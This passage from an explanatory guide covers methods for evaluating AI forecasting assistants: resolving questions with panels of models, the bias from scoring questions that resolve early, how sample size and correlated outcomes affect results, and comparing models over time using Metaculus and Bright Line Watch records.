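The developer therefore needs a way to find the doubtful cases. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, gave three models from different developers the same search results for 1,189 Kalshi questions. Their combined vote was right 83.4% of the time. It was right 97.9% of the time on the 47% of questions where all three agreed with high confidence, which implies about 71% accuracy on the rest. Letting the models debate reduced overall accuracy to about 76%, because some models switched from right answers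 to wrong ones that other models had given confidently.

For a panel of 200 questions, a developer could accept the models' confident, unanimous answers and give the remaining questions to a person. At the 13 minutes per question that Bosse and colleagues measured, the person would need about 23 hours, which is a modest amount of work for a yearly test. The person should also check a sample of the unanimous answers, since the models often made the same mistakes.

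Some outcomes remain disputed no matter who resolves them. Polymarket users traded over $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025, then argued over whether a dark jacket and trousers counted. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) tested models on 259 disputed questions in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, and the best model agreed with the final ruling 89.6% of the time. Agreement with the ruling isn't quite the same as accuracy, because many traders thought the ruling on the suit was wrong. The models were also poor at predicting disputes from a question's wording. The best was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so a developer shouldn't rely on a model to screen the panel for questions likely to be disputed.

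### Questions that resolve early

Suppose the panel includes 100 questions of the form "Will this happen by 31 December 2027?" Each event has a 20% chance of happening, spread evenly over the year, and the assistant correctly answers 20% every time. By the end of March, about five of the events have happened, and their questions resolve yes. The others cannot resolve no yet, because their events still have nine months to happen.

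If an assistant gives each of 100 events a 20% chance of happening by the end of the year, and 20 of them happen, those 20 questions can resolve yes during the year, but the other 80 can't resolve no until it ends. Anyone who scores only the resolved questions in June or September will find that events forecast at 20% happened 100% of the time, for a Brier score of (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. On the last day of the year the remaining 80 questions resolve no, and the average score drops to 0.16, the expected score for well-calibrated 20% forecasts.

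Early scoring also favours assistants that give overly high probabilities. One that gave all 100 events a 90% chance would score a near-perfect 0.01 in March but a very poor 0.65 at the end of the year.

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor US democracy, tracks possible threats to it on Metaculus. Its report *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) says that 11 of the 37 events tracked for 2025–2026 had happened by August 2026. Questions about the other events could not resolve "no" until the end of December unless the event became impossible. A score based only on the questions resolved by then would have made even excellent forecasters seem far too complacent.

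The simplest remedy is to wait for the deadline and score all 100 questions together. Questions about a fixed date also avoid the bias. For example, the same news release would show whether the unemployment rate for March 2027 was above 4.2%, whether the answer was yes or no. A developer who needs an interim result can count how many of the 100 events have happened by the end of March and compare that with the expected five. The expected number depends on an assumption about timing, and assuming an even spread would be wrong for elections or annual reports.

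Forecasts for the same deadline should also fall as the deadline approaches. If an event with a 20% chance for the year hasn't happened by the end of March, its chance for the remaining nine months is about 15%. Bright Line Watch adjusts for this by assuming a constant hazard, meaning the same risk on every remaining day. After the adjustment, most of the forecasts had been fairly stable since January.

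### How many questions are enough

A small set of questions gives a noisy result even when every question has resolved. If events forecast at 80% do have an 80% chance and are independent, the share that happens has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / n), where n is the number of questions. That is 8 percentage points with 25 questions, 4 with 100 and 2 with 400. Any result from about 64% to 96% is therefore compatible with perfect calibration when there are 25 questions, and the range narrows to about 76% to 84% with 400.

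These numbers are for questions forecast at a single probability. A panel of 400 questions spread evenly over ten probability levels has only 40 forecasts at 80%, so the standard error at that level is 6 points.

Comparing two versions can take even more questions. If their Brier scores differ by 0.01 on average, and the difference on single questions has a standard deviation of 0.1, the developer needs about 800 questions for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. In Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026), eleven bots used the same model with different search setups, and noise could explain any differences between their scores.

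Business Insider's *ChatGPT took on 160 human forecasters in a secret prediction game* describes a contest with roughly 30 questions, scored by squared error. A hedge-fund director entered ChatGPT by pasting in the rules. Business Insider reports that the organiser sent out the questions for 2025 in late 2024, which made this a rare test of a chatbot over horizons of up to a year. But 30 questions are too few to measure skill well. A forecaster who correctly gave each of 30 unrelated events an 80% chance would expect a Brier score of 0.16 with a standard error of 0.04, so luck alone could move them far up or down the ranking.

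Shared causes further reduce the evidence the scores provide, because a single recession could make many of the forecasts fail together. When every pair of outcomes has a correlation of ρ, n questions provide only as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) unrelated ones. The table uses a correlation of only 0.05.

| Questions forecast at 80% | Standard error if unrelated | Equivalent number of unrelated questions | Standard error with shared causes |
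|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8 points | 11 | 12 points |
| 100 | 4 points | 17 | 10 points |
| 400 | 2 points | 19 | 9 points |

The equivalent number can't exceed 20, however many questions the developer adds. Questions about other countries and subjects help more, as do panels for several years. Asking the same question more often doesn't help with this problem. Alam and colleagues' hourly schedule comes to nearly 10,000 requests, but the answers could be compared with only 14 monthly inflation figures.

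### When the model has been replaced

By early 2028, the developer will probably have retired the model that answered the panel in December 2026. The score would then come too late to help anyone decide whether to use that model, but the panel can still be useful.

Some of the panel's questions can close in February, April and July, giving early results while the model is still in service. Metaculus does something similar with MiniBench, a bot tournament that repeats every two weeks alongside its four-month tournament. A month of results could reveal gross overconfidence in time to correct it. The year-end results show whether the versions that did best in February also did best over the whole year. They can also show which pre-release tests, such as consistency checks or closeness to market prices, identified the better forecasters.

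The developer should ask each new model the same panel of questions. A model released in June 2027 has six more months of news than one that answered at the start of the year, and it only has to predict half as far ahead, so it should score better even if it is no more skilful. For a fair comparison, the developer has to keep the old model running and have both models answer on the same day.

Keeping one model unchanged also helps in judging the progress of others. Metaculus kept a simple GPT-4o bot with a single prompt as a control. Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* (2025) reports that it ranked 4th among the bots in the third quarter of 2024, 17th in the fourth and 44th, second to last, in the first quarter of 2025. Its rank fell because the other bots improved.

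Stored search results also let researchers compare newer models with older ones. Bosse and colleagues gathered evidence on their questions in October 2025 and later gave it to Gemini 3 Pro, which came out after they had finished the research. The instructions included the date of the research, so the new model forecast from the same point in time as the older ones. This method tests a model's judgment separately from its skill at searching, but it is reliable only if the new model's training data contain none of the outcomes.

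Finally, the developer can use the resolved questions to train the next model, as Turtel and colleagues did with news events, but must keep some of the panel out of training for testing. The order of the training questions also matters. Paleka and colleagues point out that training a model on an election result may reveal who won the earlier primary. A later training question about the primary would then test the model's memory instead of its forecasting.

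### Public records of AI forecasts

Nobody seems to have published a full grading of an ordinary assistant's answers to open questions about the coming year. The published results for 2025 and 2026 come mostly from systems answering precise questions. In the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, for example, the AI forecasting system Mantic came eighth out of more than 550 human and AI entrants, according to Bright Line Watch.

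Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) comes closer to the record that a developer would need. It stores dated forecasts, with reasons, from three AI systems (Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch) beside the Metaculus community's forecasts. Resolved and annulled questions stay visible, so nobody can improve the record later by removing questions that the forecasters got wrong. The forecast dates differ by up to eight weeks, which gives the later forecasts an advantage.

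The stored reasons have already helped to settle questions. One question was whether a senior US military leader would join an election campaign or accept a civilian executive post in 2025–2026. The Metaculus community put the chance at 7%, while two AI systems, Preseen and FutureSearch, put it at 100% and 99%. The two high forecasts would have looked reckless without their explanations, which cited Nancy Lacore, a former vice admiral who had filed to run for Congress in January, within six months of leaving active duty. Her filing met the criteria, and Metaculus resolved the question as yes. Evidence from the AI systems also led Metaculus to resolve another question as yes and to annul a third, which had faulty criteria.

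In four other cases, the systems gave high probabilities because of past events that Bright Line Watch did not consider sufficient. Preseen put the chance that a state would lose its law against abusive lawsuits at 98%, compared with the community's 3%. Many of the largest disagreements were about whether something had already happened. The community's forecasts and the median AI forecasts had a correlation of 0.88 on the questions for 2027–2028, where nothing could have happened yet, compared with 0.30 for 2025–2026. A developer who finds a large gap between two forecasts should read the reasons for them before treating the gap as a difference in forecasting skill.
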